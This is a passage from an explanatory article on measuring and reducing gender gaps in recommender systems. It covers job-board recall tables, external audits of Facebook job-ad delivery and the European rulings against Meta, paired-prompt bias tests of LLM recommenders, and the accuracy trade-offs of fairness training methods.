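| Managerial | 0.30 (100) | 0.50 (100) | −0.20 | −0.36 to −0.02 | Concern |
| Administrative | 0.60 (800) | 0.59 (600) | +0.01 | −0.06 to +0.08 | No concern |
| Sales | 0.55 (2,000) | 0.60 (2,000) | −0.05 | −0.09 to −0.01 | No concern |
| Care | 0.70 (300) | 0.55 (40) | +0.15 | −0.04 to +0.35 | More data needed |
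| Construction | 0.25 (12) | 0.50 (240) | −0.25 | −0.45 to +0.12 | More data needed |

The sales gap is statistically significant but smaller than the minimum the board chose to act on. A reader who thinks a gap of 0.05 is too large can see it in the table and disagree. Construction has the largest gap but also the smallest cell, so ranking categories by gap alone would put the least certain result first.

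The board may also want to guarantee everyone a minimum level of service, such as a recall of at least 0.40. Himmelreich and colleagues describe two ways to test this. An "optimist" assumes that the system meets the standard until the data show otherwise, while a "pessimist" assumes that it doesn't. With their formula, the plausible range for women's recall on construction jobs is roughly 0.05 to 0.46, so the board passes the optimist's test and fails the pessimist's. For women who want managerial jobs, the range is about 0.22 to 0.38, so the board fails both tests because the whole range is below 0.40.

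The pessimist's test is better for jobs because it gives the company a reason to collect more data. Under the optimist's test, a company can pass by having too little data to reveal a problem. In the construction case, if recall stayed the same for both groups, 32 cases from women instead of 12 would be enough for the interval to exclude zero. The board should set the new number of cases in advance, because checking after every case and stopping as soon as the interval excludes zero would make a false alarm much more likely.

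## Auditing a recommender from outside

A job board can run random tests on its own users, but researchers and regulators usually can't see a company's data or code. They can still give the system two inputs that differ in only one respect and compare the results. On an advertising platform, they can vary the item by placing advertisements for two different jobs with the same target audience and budget, then use the platform's reports to compare how many women and men saw each one. With a chatbot that recommends jobs, they can vary the user by making the same request twice and mentioning the user's gender in only one version.

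### Facebook's delivery of job advertisements

Advertisers on Facebook choose who is eligible to see an ad, but Facebook decides which of those people see it. It holds an automatic auction for each ad space. The result depends on the advertisers' bids and on Facebook's estimate of how likely the user is to respond to each ad. An employer who wants to reach everyone can therefore end up reaching mostly men.

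*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) tested this with ads for eleven types of job. All the ads had the same budget, ran for the same 24 hours, and targeted the same people, drawn from about 1.8 million North Carolina voter records. Each job's ad had five versions, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, or nobody.

The audience for the lumber job ads was 90% men, while the audience for the supermarket cashier job ads was 85% women. Facebook doesn't report users' race, so the researchers targeted white voters in some regions and Black voters in others, then inferred race from where people saw the ads. By this measure, the audience for the lumber job ads was 72% white, and the audience for the taxi driver job ads was 75% Black.

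A skewed audience for a single ad proves little, because women may cost more to reach or be online less. When the researchers ran another ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50, the share of men fell from over 55% at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest. But these factors affected all the job ads equally, so they can't explain why ads for lumber and cashier jobs reached such different people.

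Users' reactions don't fully explain it either. In a separate test, the researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When the ads targeted all US users, the audience was still roughly 60% men for the hidden masculine pictures, compared with roughly 45% for the feminine ones. Facebook's software had evidently classified the pictures and predicted who would be interested.

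Ali and colleagues report results for each job type separately and compare all 55 pairs of jobs. Most of the differences remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. They caution that the results describe their own ads and may not hold for every lumber or cashier ad.

### Controlling for qualifications

Facebook could reply that more men than women are qualified for lumber work. This matters legally, because US law allows employers to target job ads by genuine qualifications but not by gender. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, addressed this by comparing ads for the same kind of job at two companies, in fields or workforces with different shares of women:

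| Job | Fewer women | More women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18% in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops) |

Someone who can deliver pizza can probably also deliver groceries, so if a platform chose audiences only by qualifications, the two ads in each pair should reach about the same mix of women and men. A difference suggests that the platform has learned who usually does each job.

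The researchers ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, with three different audiences and $50 per ad. On Facebook, the gap was statistically significant in all nine comparisons, and the ad for the company or field with more women also reached more women. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine gaps was significant, and barely so.

The LinkedIn result is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it may seem. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from location by targeting men in half of North Carolina's counties and women in the other half. But LinkedIn hides the location when very few people in a county see an ad, which left the gender unknown for 31% to 44% of views in one set of tests. Women accounted for 233 of the remaining 474 views (49%) for Domino's and 232 of the remaining 426 (54%) for Instacart. The 95% interval for the difference runs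 from about −1 to +12 percentage points, so a moderate skew is still possible. The interval should be wider if some people saw an ad more than once.

The ads in these tests were set to reach people likely to apply. When Imana and colleagues instead set Facebook ads to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but were still significant for at least two of the three audiences for each job. An employer's choice of goal can therefore increase the skew, but it isn't the only cause.

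The first audit shows how much the audience differs between kinds of work, but not how much of that difference is due to qualifications. The second largely rules out qualifications as an explanation, but it measures gaps only between similar jobs in three categories, with separate results for each category.

### How pooling job types would hide the skew

Global Witness, a UK-based campaign group, ran a similar test in Britain. Arab News reported what share of each ad's audience belonged to the majority gender, and the table assumes that everyone else belonged to the other:

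| Job advertised | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 4% | 96% |
| Pilot | 25% | 75% |
| Psychologist | 77% | 23% |
| Nursery nurse | 95% | 5% |
| All four, weighted equally | 50.25% | 49.75% |

The audiences for individual ads were on average 36 percentage points away from an even split between women and men, but the pooled audience was only 0.25 points away. An auditor who checked only whether women and men saw job ads equally often would have found almost perfect balance.

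The skews cancel this completely partly because Global Witness tested two jobs that skewed toward men and two that skewed toward women. In the Netherlands, according to Ekklesia, 97% of the people who saw its receptionist ad were women and 79% of those who saw its chef ad were men. Weighting the two ads equally gives an audience that is 41% men, which is much closer to even than either ad's audience. In the US audit, the lumber and supermarket ads would together have had an audience that was 52.5% men.

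The pooled figure also depends on how many people see each ad. If ten times as many people had seen the British mechanic ad as saw each of the others, the pooled audience would have been 82% men. Advertisers' budgets could therefore change the pooled figure even if Facebook's delivery of each ad stayed the same.

### The Dutch and French decisions

Global Witness repeated its tests in other countries. For the French and Dutch tests, it ran job ads over two-day periods between February and April 2023, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) explains that the group used a campaign objective that left Facebook to predict which users the ads should reach. The group and its local partners then took the results to equality bodies in both countries.

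On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing Facebook job ads to Dutch users (MediaLaws, *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice disadvantages one group, even if unintentionally. The institute said that Facebook had mainly shown women "typically female professions", and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent this (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*).

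France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, also found indirect discrimination in a decision dated 10 October 2025. Global Witness brought the case with two French women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures (Digital Watch, *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*). The watchdog gave Meta three months to outline corrective measures (Kumararajah, *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability*). Meta publicly rejected the decision in early November (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

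Global Witness reports that Facebook said in its defence in the earlier British case that its system tries to show people the ads that will interest them most. This is a reasonable aim for most advertising, but a woman who would like to be a mechanic has no way of knowing that she missed an ad for the job.

### Meta's changes in the United States

The 2019 and 2021 audits describe an older version of Facebook's system. After a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing ads, Meta built software that adjusts bids during a campaign to make an ad's audience more balanced. It later voluntarily extended the software to job and credit ads. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the software in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* by running the same ads with and without it. The software reduced the imbalance, but the ads also reached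 fewer people.

The settlement measures each ad separately, so ads that skew in opposite directions can't cancel out. For each ad, it compares women's share of the views with their share of all ad views among the people the advertiser targeted. For at least 91.7% of housing ads with 1,000 or more views, the two shares must differ by no more than 10 percentage points.

However, the target pools all housing ads, so it could miss a problem concentrated in one category. Suppose the same target applied to job ads, and ads for mechanics made up 5% of them. Meta could meet the target even if the audience for every mechanic ad were 95% men. A separate target for each type of job would prevent this.

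### The paired-prompt test

People also ask chatbots for recommendations. The language model behind the chatbot may have only the prompt and no record of what the user has clicked on. This makes a paired test cheap, because the auditor doesn't need to recruit users or buy ads.

The auditor first sends a neutral prompt, such as a request for 25 films for a fan of a certain director, then repeats it twice, describing the person once as a *female* fan and once as a *male* fan. Many auditors compare each list with the neutral one using *Jaccard similarity*, the number of items that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two lists of ten that share eight items contain twelve different items, so their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67.

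The auditor repeats this for many directors or user histories and averages the similarity for each group. Two common summaries then compare the groups:

SNSR = highest group average − lowest group average

SNSV = standard deviation of the group averages

SNSR and SNSV stand for *sensitive-to-neutral similarity range* and *sensitive-to-neutral similarity variance*, although SNSV is a standard deviation. If the average similarity is 0.60 for women, 0.80 for men and 0.70 for non-binary people, SNSR is 0.20 and SNSV is 0.08. Higher scores mean that mentioning some groups changes the recommendations more than mentioning others. This can happen when a model treats men as the default, so that adding "male" changes the recommendations little and adding "female" changes them a lot.

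But the scores don't show *how* the lists change. Suppose a model recommends ten jobs in response to each of three prompts:

| Prompt | Managerial | Administrative | Other | Similarity to neutral list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3 | 3 | 4 | – |
| Woman | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Man | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.67 |

For the woman, the model has replaced two managerial jobs with administrative ones, and for the man it has done the opposite. Both lists share eight jobs with the neutral list, so SNSR and SNSV are zero, yet the man gets five times as many managerial jobs as the woman. Comparing their lists directly would show that they share only six jobs, but only a count by category would show who gets which kind of work.

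Both scores are also zero when mentioning any group replaces every item in the list. A model gets the same perfect score as one that ignores gender even if its lists for women and men share no items with the neutral list or with each other.

A changed list isn't necessarily unfair. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, a survey by Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), points out that the difference may reflect real preferences. That explanation is more plausible when the prompt names only a favourite director than when it includes a long viewing history, and more plausible for films than for jobs. Some researchers instead measure whether the change makes the recommendations less useful to one group, but this requires reliable evidence of what each person wants.

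### Films and music from Gemini

Sah, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems*, ran the test on Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model. Their prompts covered 1,000 film directors, 1,000 musicians and eight attributes, including gender, age, race and religion. The model recommended 25 titles each time, with its randomness settings at zero to minimize the effect of chance on the lists.

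Religion made the largest difference. Its SNSR, measured with Jaccard similarity, was 0.260 for films and 0.348 for music, compared with 0.035 and 0.039 for gender. The gap is partly due to the number of options, since the prompts named four religions but only two genders.

The gender results also contain an inconsistency. With two groups, SNSV must be exactly half of SNSR. For films, SNSR is 0.0349, so SNSV should be about 0.0175, but the reported value is 0.0134. Either one of the figures is wrong or the calculation used more than the two genders listed. Sah and colleagues report films and music separately but don't break these scores down by genre, so a low gender score doesn't rule out that the recommender suggests more romances to women and more action films to men.

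### Asking the model to be fair

If mentioning a person's gender changes the recommendations, an obvious remedy is to tell the model not to let gender affect them. Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) tested this in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, using job and news recommendations from three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For each of 300 users per dataset, the prompt listed ten jobs or news stories from the user's history and asked for five more titles.

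The researchers didn't state gender or age directly. They replaced "this user" with "her", "him" or "them", or with a role that suggests an age, such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen". They then tried three additions to the prompt. The first told the model that it was an unbiased recommender, the second asked it to reflect on possible biases and be fair to every group, and the third also named the attribute in question. These are the SNSR scores for jobs, using Jaccard similarity:

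| Attribute | Model | No addition | Unbiased role | Avoid bias | Avoid bias, attribute named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Gemma | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.180 |
| Gender | Llama | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.121 | 0.027 |
| Gender | Mistral | 0.106 | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.080 |
| Age | Gemma | 0.571 | 0.366 | 0.467 | 0.360 |
| Age | Llama | 0.504 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 0.191 |
| Age | Mistral | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.286 | 0.293 |

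The best result was for Llama and age, where the second addition reduced SNSV by 74%, from 0.208 to 0.054. Rotar and colleagues conclude that instructions to avoid bias generally help. That holds for age, where eight of the nine scores improved, but seven of the nine gender scores got worse. Differences between gender groups were much smaller to begin with, so there was less room for improvement.

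The additions also sometimes made the recommendations less accurate. For news, two of the three lowered Llama's accuracy score for the neutral prompt from 0.61 to about 0.46.

The news results also show that a score near zero, which suggests almost perfect fairness, can be misleading. Mentioning any age group changed the lists so much that they had almost nothing in common with the neutral ones, yet SNSR for age was at most 0.011 for every model and prompt. Part of the problem is that Jaccard similarity counts two differently worded titles as different even if they mean the same thing. The researchers therefore also used BERTScore, which compares meanings, and recommend it for this kind of test.

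Naming the attribute also had a side effect on news recommendations. When the prompt said "her" and warned against gender bias, the models recommended more stories about women's achievements and women's sport, while the lists for "him" and "them" changed little. A woman whose history showed no interest in women's sport could get more of it because of the warning. The researchers found this by counting gendered words and reading the lists, not from their fairness scores, SNSR and SNSV, which they don't break down by type of job or news.

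### Changes inside the model

A recommendation list that stays the same when the user's stated gender changes might not mean that the model ignored gender. To account for this, *Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, August 2026) introduced FairGap, a benchmark that measures changes both in the recommendations and inside the model. It tests six open models on film, book and game recommendations. The two prompts in each pair contain the same history of up to 20 items and differ only in a statement such as "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man".

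The benchmark compares the two lists of ten directly, without a neutral prompt. Its *output shift* is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share nothing, and changes near the top count more. These are the averages over the six models:

| | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.453 | 0.631 | 0.707 |
| Books | 0.684 | 0.817 | 0.836 |
| Games | 0.676 | 0.582 | 0.406 |

These are large changes for one sentence, but some of the shift may have little to do with identity. Language models can be sensitive to small changes in wording, and lists can easily differ when the catalogue has hundreds of thousands of books. A useful control would add an irrelevant statement, such as "The user has a garden", and measure how much the list changes.

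To measure the *internal shift*, Lu and colleagues compare the numbers the model computes at four depths while processing each prompt. The internal shifts were much smaller than the output shifts and only weakly correlated with them, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.22 depending on the domain and attribute. For some users, the recommendation list stayed fairly stable even though the internal shift was large.

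The researchers also tried to suppress the internal signal for gender. In the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, an open model, this reduced the internal shift on films from 0.00108 to 0.00014, but the output shift more than doubled, from 0.359 to 0.764. Output shifts also rose in both measured tests on a smaller Qwen model. An engineer who checked only the internal shift would have thought the model had become fairer, even though its recommendations depended more on users' stated gender.

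An internal shift is useful mainly as a warning that the recommendations could change under a different prompt. It isn't a harm in itself, since a model given the sentence "The user is a woman" has to represent it somehow. Measuring the shift requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for closed systems.

The prompts also work on closed models. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) included a film recommendation test in a broader fairness evaluation. On a scale where 1 is fairest, GPT-4.1 scored 0.77, Claude 4 0.75 and o4-mini 0.39. Each model gets one score for recommendation, with no breakdown by genre.

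FairGap comes closer to measuring categories, because it checks how well each list matches the genres in the user's history. It reports the absolute difference between the two lists' match scores, which averaged 0.235 for Gemma's film recommendations when comparing genders. The absolute difference doesn't show which gender got the better match or which genres differed between the lists, and the main results are reported by domain, not by genre.

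### Adding categories to the test

An auditor can use the same prompts to measure category gaps by labelling each recommended item with its category and counting the labels for each group. In the news test, the models had already written a category beside each title, and the researchers used these categories to measure accuracy. Counting them separately for "her" and "him" would show whether one group got more sport or less business news.

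The paired design also makes the result more precise. Suppose a model recommends five jobs for each of 300 histories, and managerial jobs fill an average of 0.9 places per list with "her" and 1.4 with "him". The gap is half a job per list, or 10 percentage points of category coverage. Each history appears in both versions, so the auditor can subtract one count from the other and average the differences. Some histories lead to more managerial recommendations than others, but the subtraction removes most of this variation because it affects both versions. The auditor can then bootstrap the 300 differences to get an interval for the gap in each job category.

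## What closing the category gaps costs

A company that finds a gap between women and men in some category can change how it trains its recommender or combine recommenders it already has. Kheya and colleagues add a training penalty for unequal category shares. Wang and colleagues focus training on badly served cells. Taturyan and colleagues combine several finished rankers. All these methods can narrow gaps, but they differ in how much they reduce accuracy and for which users.

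### Penalising unequal shares

A recommender learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly it predicts people's choices. Kheya and colleagues add the Gender Balance Score for category coverage to this loss:

total loss = α × Gender Balance Score + (1 − α) × recommendation loss

With α at zero, this is ordinary training. A higher α puts more weight on equal shares and less on accuracy. For each batch of users, the software produces lists of 50 items, compares each category's average share in women's and men's lists, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss. A tiny change in an item's score usually leaves the top 50 unchanged, so comparing the shares wouldn't show which way to adjust the parameters. The researchers therefore replace the sharp cut-off with a smooth one for this step.

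Coverage doesn't measure whether people want the items, so giving men more romances reduces the penalty as much as giving women fewer.

The researchers tried values of α from 0 to 0.6 and chose one for each model that reduced the gap without what they considered a significant loss of performance. Small values sometimes made the gap wider. These are the results for the chosen values, with GBS again meaning the version based on coverage:

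| Dataset | Model | NDCG | Change | GBS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | MF | 0.1979 → 0.1794 | −9% | 0.0288 → 0.0228 | −21% |
| MovieLens-100K | VAE-CF | 0.1643 → 0.1575 | −4% | 0.0187 → 0.0140 | −25% |
| MovieLens-100K | NeuMF | 0.2402 → 0.2305 | −4% | 0.1723 → 0.0333 | −81% |
| MovieLens-1M | MF | 0.1522 → 0.1158 | −24% | 0.1775 → 0.1160 | −35% |
| MovieLens-1M | VAE-CF | 0.1473 → 0.1423 | −3% | 0.2551 → 0.2229 | −13% |
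| MovieLens-1M | NeuMF | 0.1336 → 0.1359 | +2% | 0.3096 → 0.1503 | −51% |
| Yelp | MF | 0.1209 → 0.0773 | −36% | 0.0358 → 0.0159 | −56% |
| Yelp | VAE-CF | 0.0985 → 0.0961 | −2% | 0.0045 → 0.0021 | −53% |
| Yelp | NeuMF | 0.1794 → 0.1124 | −37% | 0.0592 → 0.0309 | −48% |

NeuMF on MovieLens-100K is the best case. Without the penalty, about 9% of the content of women's lists would have to change category to match men's. With the penalty, that share dropped to under 2%, and NDCG fell by only 4%.

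Kheya and colleagues say that the penalty improves fairness "without substantial degradation" in performance. That fits six of the nine results, and the median loss of NDCG is 4%, but in the other three results, models lost between 24% and 37%. For comparison, *Aligning Performance with Contribution* (2026) tested 100 combinations of two other fairness weights on MovieLens-100K, and high settings reduced NDCG by about 5% to 10%.

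NDCG can also hide a loss. On MovieLens-1M, NeuMF's NDCG rose slightly, perhaps because the penalty kept the model from fitting its training data too closely. But its hit ratio fell from 0.911 to 0.833, which means the share of users who wanted none of their 50 recommended films rose from 9% to 17%. For matrix factorisation on Yelp, the equivalent share rose from 14% to 25%. The researchers report these figures for women and men together, so readers can't tell which group lost more.

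Because coverage ignores order, the penalty can make a list of 50 more equal overall while the top becomes less equal. On MovieLens-100K, the CMRR version of the score rose slightly for matrix factorisation and from 0.0026 to 0.0037 for VAE-CF. It fell in the other seven cases. Both increases may be noise, and the penalty may have had little real gap to remove, since chance alone could explain both models' coverage scores on this dataset.

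### Giving badly served cells more weight

Wang and colleagues keep the ordinary recommendation loss but calculate it separately for each cell, such as women and horror films. In a cell, the loss is high when the model fails to score the films people chose above films they didn't choose. The training then repeats these steps for each batch of data:

1. It shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most increases the cell's loss, and measures the loss there. A cell whose loss rises sharply after a small shift is likely to do badly on new data, even if its ordinary training loss is low.
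2. It estimates how much training on that cell would reduce the loss in every cell, counting reductions in high-loss cells more.
3. It raises the weights of the cells that would help most, rescales all the weights to add up to 1, and adjusts the model to reduce the weighted sum of the losses.

The second step is there because cells share users and films. Training on data from men who like horror also teaches the model about horror films, which helps women who like them.

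The researchers also limit every predicted score to a fixed range. The ordinary loss compares films a user chose with films they didn't, so it doesn't prevent the model from scoring all horror films lower than all crime films. Someone who likes both would then be recommended mostly crime films.

These are the results in their own tests, before and after. Variation is the coefficient of variation used earlier:

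| Dataset | NDCG | Recall in the worst-served quarter of cells | Variation across all cells | Variation between user groups within a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.361 → 0.361 | 0.240 → 0.302 | 0.203 → 0.065 | 0.089 → 0.043 |
| Tenrec | 0.175 → 0.182 | 0.270 → 0.308 | 0.127 → 0.079 | 0.045 → 0.032 |
| LastFM-2B | 0.166 → 0.170 | 0.054 → 0.096 | 0.340 → 0.177 | 0.076 → 0.065 |

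The reweighting probably lowers accuracy somewhat, but the method also limits the scores, which makes up for the loss. Together they didn't seem to reduce accuracy, and they improved it on two datasets. In separate tests of each part, limiting the scores improved accuracy on all three datasets. Used alone, it gave the best accuracy of any version but did little for fairness. A company that already limits its scores would therefore probably lose some accuracy by adding the reweighting. With LightGCN, a stronger model, the full method lowered NDCG by about 1%.

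The results for individual cells on MovieLens-1M show who gained. The table leaves out science fiction, where recall fell for both women and men:

| Genre | Women's recall | Men's recall | Gap (women − men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | 0.215 → 0.296 | 0.247 → 0.327 | −0.033 → −0.031 |
| Children's | 0.322 → 0.336 | 0.258 → 0.307 | +0.064 → +0.029 |
| Romance | 0.317 → 0.314 | 0.267 → 0.304 | +0.050 → +0.009 |
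| Adventure | 0.308 → 0.316 | 0.359 → 0.352 | −0.051 → −0.036 |
| Crime | 0.358 → 0.338 | 0.398 → 0.364 | −0.041 → −0.026 |

Recall changed more between genres than between women and men. It rose by about 0.08 for horror fans of both genders, which left the horror gap almost unchanged, and fell for crime fans of both genders. This follows from the researchers' criterion, which requires similar recall in every cell. The result is good for women who like horror, whose recall rose by 38%, but a company that only wanted to treat women and men equally would have had no reason to make crime recommendations worse for everyone.

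### Mixing finished rankers

Taturyan and colleagues choose how often to use each of several trained rankers, as they did on their simulated job platform. They look for the proportions that give the highest total utility while keeping the average squared distance from a target, as defined earlier, within a limit in every category. This limit keeps the gap small and the average utility near the target. Because a mixture's utility is a weighted average of its rankers' utilities, they can find the best proportions from a small table of numbers.

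Suppose a job board has two rankers:

| | Managerial gap | Administrative gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ranker 1 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Ranker 2 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Ranker 1 for a third of requests, ranker 2 for the rest | 0.00 | +0.13 |

The mixture closes the managerial gap, but its proportions apply to every category, and no mixture of these two rankers can bring the administrative gap below 0.10. The method therefore needs a varied set of rankers. For MovieLens-1M, the researchers used 19, including one that orders films randomly, one that ranks them by popularity, and two trained only on women or only on men. Others gave a genre's relevant films five times the usual weight for the gender that chose that genre less often.

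Taturyan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the gaps and utility levels will carry over to new users, which they say makes their trade-offs reliable. But their bound is far too loose to help with MovieLens, where they had about 1,250 users for choosing the proportions, 28% of them women. At 95% confidence, the bound allows sampling error to add more than 1 to a gap, and 1 is the largest gap possible. Reducing that allowance to 0.05 would take roughly 550,000 users. A large platform may have that many, but for MovieLens the results on test users are much better evidence than the proof.

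### A direct comparison on MovieLens-1M

Taturyan and colleagues compared the three methods on the six-genre version of MovieLens-1M. They divided the users in the same proportions as in their simulation and averaged the results over ten random splits. They compared each method with the same kind of recommender trained without the fairness method:

| Method | Gaps between women and men | Utility by genre | Computing time per setting |
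|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, with targets at 90% of the ordinary ranker's utility | Narrower in every genre | Changed by less than 10% in every genre | Under 10 milliseconds, after 2 minutes of training |
| Reweighting | Narrower overall, wider for horror | From −21% for science fiction to +51% for horror | 38 minutes |
| Share penalty | Closed for romance and children's films | Halved for women in romance | About 2 minutes |

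The share penalty did the most damage to a single cell, because women in this data want more romance than men do. It was also hard to tune, because its smallest non-zero weight gave the smallest gap and higher weights only lowered utility.

Reweighting caused large changes in the gaps, narrowing some and widening others. The wider horror gap isn't necessarily a failure, because a gap can grow even when both groups are better off. If women's utility in a genre is 0.10 and men's is 0.12, and both rise by half, the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.03.

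Mixing did best in a comparison designed by the researchers who proposed it. They judged all three methods by the measure that mixing directly controls, whereas reweighting aims for equal recall across cells and the share penalty aims for equal category shares. They also rewrote the code for the share penalty and ran reweighting with its original settings instead of tuning it for the new test. Their measure counts differences in taste as gaps, so some of the gap that mixing removed may have reflected good recommendations for women who like romance.

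Each of the three papers found that its own method gave the best overall balance or the fairest results. *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Boratto, Fenu and colleagues, 2022) noted that researchers had usually compared a new fairness method only with models that ignored fairness. It tested a range of earlier methods under one protocol. A similar independent test of these three methods would be more convincing than each paper's own comparison. It should also vary the groups, because one set of six film genres is a narrow basis for choosing a method for a job board. *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rahmani, 2022) found that the definition of the user groups strongly affected how well one such method worked.

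### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Suppose a job board could replace its current recommender with one of three others:

| | Women's recall, managerial jobs | Men's recall, managerial jobs | Gap (women − men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| A | 0.35 | 0.43 | −0.08 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
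| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

C is pure levelling down. B is harder to judge. It is better for women than the current system, but compared with A, men lose 0.07 and women gain only 0.01. Someone who saw only the gaps would rate B and C as equally good, and both as better than A.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why this happens so often. A parity rule requires two rates to match but doesn't set the level at which they match. Developers then look for the most accurate system that satisfies the rule. Changing the system's least confident decisions in both groups loses the least accuracy, and it raises the rate for the worse-served group while lowering it for the better-served one. They ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and both reached parity partly by lowering results for the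 better-off group. They add that the usual reports give only the difference between the two rates, so readers can't see that one of them fell.

Their main example is a cancer screening system that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Making it miss more in white patients too would equalize the miss rates but help nobody. Recommendation is similar in that removing managerial jobs from men's lists frees no space in women's, because women and men don't compete for places in the same list.

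Levelling down is easier to justify when the item is scarce. If fewer men see a vacancy, the women who apply have less competition. That argument doesn't apply to films, which any number of people can watch, and it is weak even for jobs, because under C most women who want managerial work still don't see the vacancies.

Imana and colleagues point out that Meta's advertising settlement allows levelling down, since Meta can meet its targets by showing an ad to fewer people in the over-represented group. The settlement also counts views rather than people, so showing an ad repeatedly to the same women would count as progress. In their tests, Meta's software raised the advertiser's cost for each person reached, so ads reached fewer people. When they split the advertiser's budget instead, ads reached more people in every demographic group than with Meta's software, and at a lower cost. Much of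 the loss therefore came from how Meta pursued balance, and was avoidable.

### Utility targets and when they fail

A mixture that maximises total utility can still level down within a category, for example by making managerial recommendations worse for everyone and gaining the utility back elsewhere. To prevent this, Taturyan and colleagues set a target for each category as a percentage of the ordinary ranker's utility in that category. On MovieLens-1M, mixtures with and without targets reached the same total utility and the same largest gap, but without targets the less-served group lost much more in the worst-affected genre.

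Sometimes no mixture can satisfy the conditions. If every ranker serves women worse on managerial jobs, so will every mixture of them. Even when the gaps run in both directions, the mixture that balances them may fall short of the target, or may open a gap in another category. This table gives the number of splits, out of ten, on which the researchers found a solution. The allowed gap is in standard errors of the ordinary ranker's gap:

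| Allowed gap | Target 100% | Target 95% | Target 90% | Target 85% | Target 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 standard errors | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 standard errors | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 or more | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The main comparison allowed gaps of up to four standard errors, the smallest limit tested at which targets of 90% or lower could always be met. With stricter limits, a company would have to lower its targets or train better rankers. The researchers suggest training rankers whose gaps run in the opposite direction by giving extra weight to one group's interest in one category.

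Their targets also have a flaw in that the condition measures distance from the target in either direction, so a mixture can fail because its utility is too high. Suppose the ordinary ranker's managerial utility is 0.12, the target is 80% of that, or 0.096, and the allowed gap is 0.04. A mixture with no gap must then have an average utility within about 0.009 of 0.096. One that kept the full 0.12 would fail, so lowering the target can require a loss of utility rather than just permit it.

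The company could avoid this by setting a floor that both women's and men's utility must meet in each category, limiting the gap separately, and letting utility rise as high as it can. For mixtures, this calculation is even simpler than the original. The approach is close to the *minimum rate constraints* that Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend, which set a lowest acceptable level of performance for every group. In the job board example, a floor of 0.35 would rule out C and the current system but allow A and B.

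### Who should choose the trade-off

By default, the engineer who sets α or the targets decides how much accuracy to give up and who loses it. Taturyan and colleagues argue that whoever makes this choice should see the losses first, and that a company should be able to revise it. Mixing makes revision easy, as does the method in *Post-Training Fairness Control* (2026), which trains a recommender once and then offers several levels of fairness, five in its experiments.

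A setting that can be changed at any time is also easy to loosen when it hurts revenue. A sensible compromise is to fix the floors and the largest acceptable gap in advance, then choose among the systems that pass after comparing their trade-offs. Engineers shouldn't set those limits alone, since users bear most of the losses and know which ones matter.

For jobs and housing, regulators have a strong claim to set the minimum because discrimination law already applies, but they need to see the costs as well as the gaps. Under Meta's settlement, an outside reviewer checks whether enough ads meet the limits. Meta proposes and pays the reviewer, with the Justice Department's consent. According to Imana and colleagues, the reviewer receives no information on costs. The agreed targets also differ by attribute, requiring 91.7% of ads to be close to balance for gender but only 81% for estimated race.

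Ekstrand (2022), in *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys*, argues that the approach to fairness should depend on the particular problem. A film service has good reason to put accuracy first. Halving women's utility for romance to match men's would annoy many people and help few. The service would do better to find cells with poor recall, such as women who like horror, and improve those without imposing equal shares on everyone.

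A job platform should accept a larger loss of accuracy, because a missed vacancy can affect someone's income for years. The measured loss may also be exaggerated, because some suggestions that women would welcome count as mistakes when the record of their interests is incomplete. Before rejecting a fairer system as too inaccurate, the platform should compare it with the current one using the random tests described earlier.

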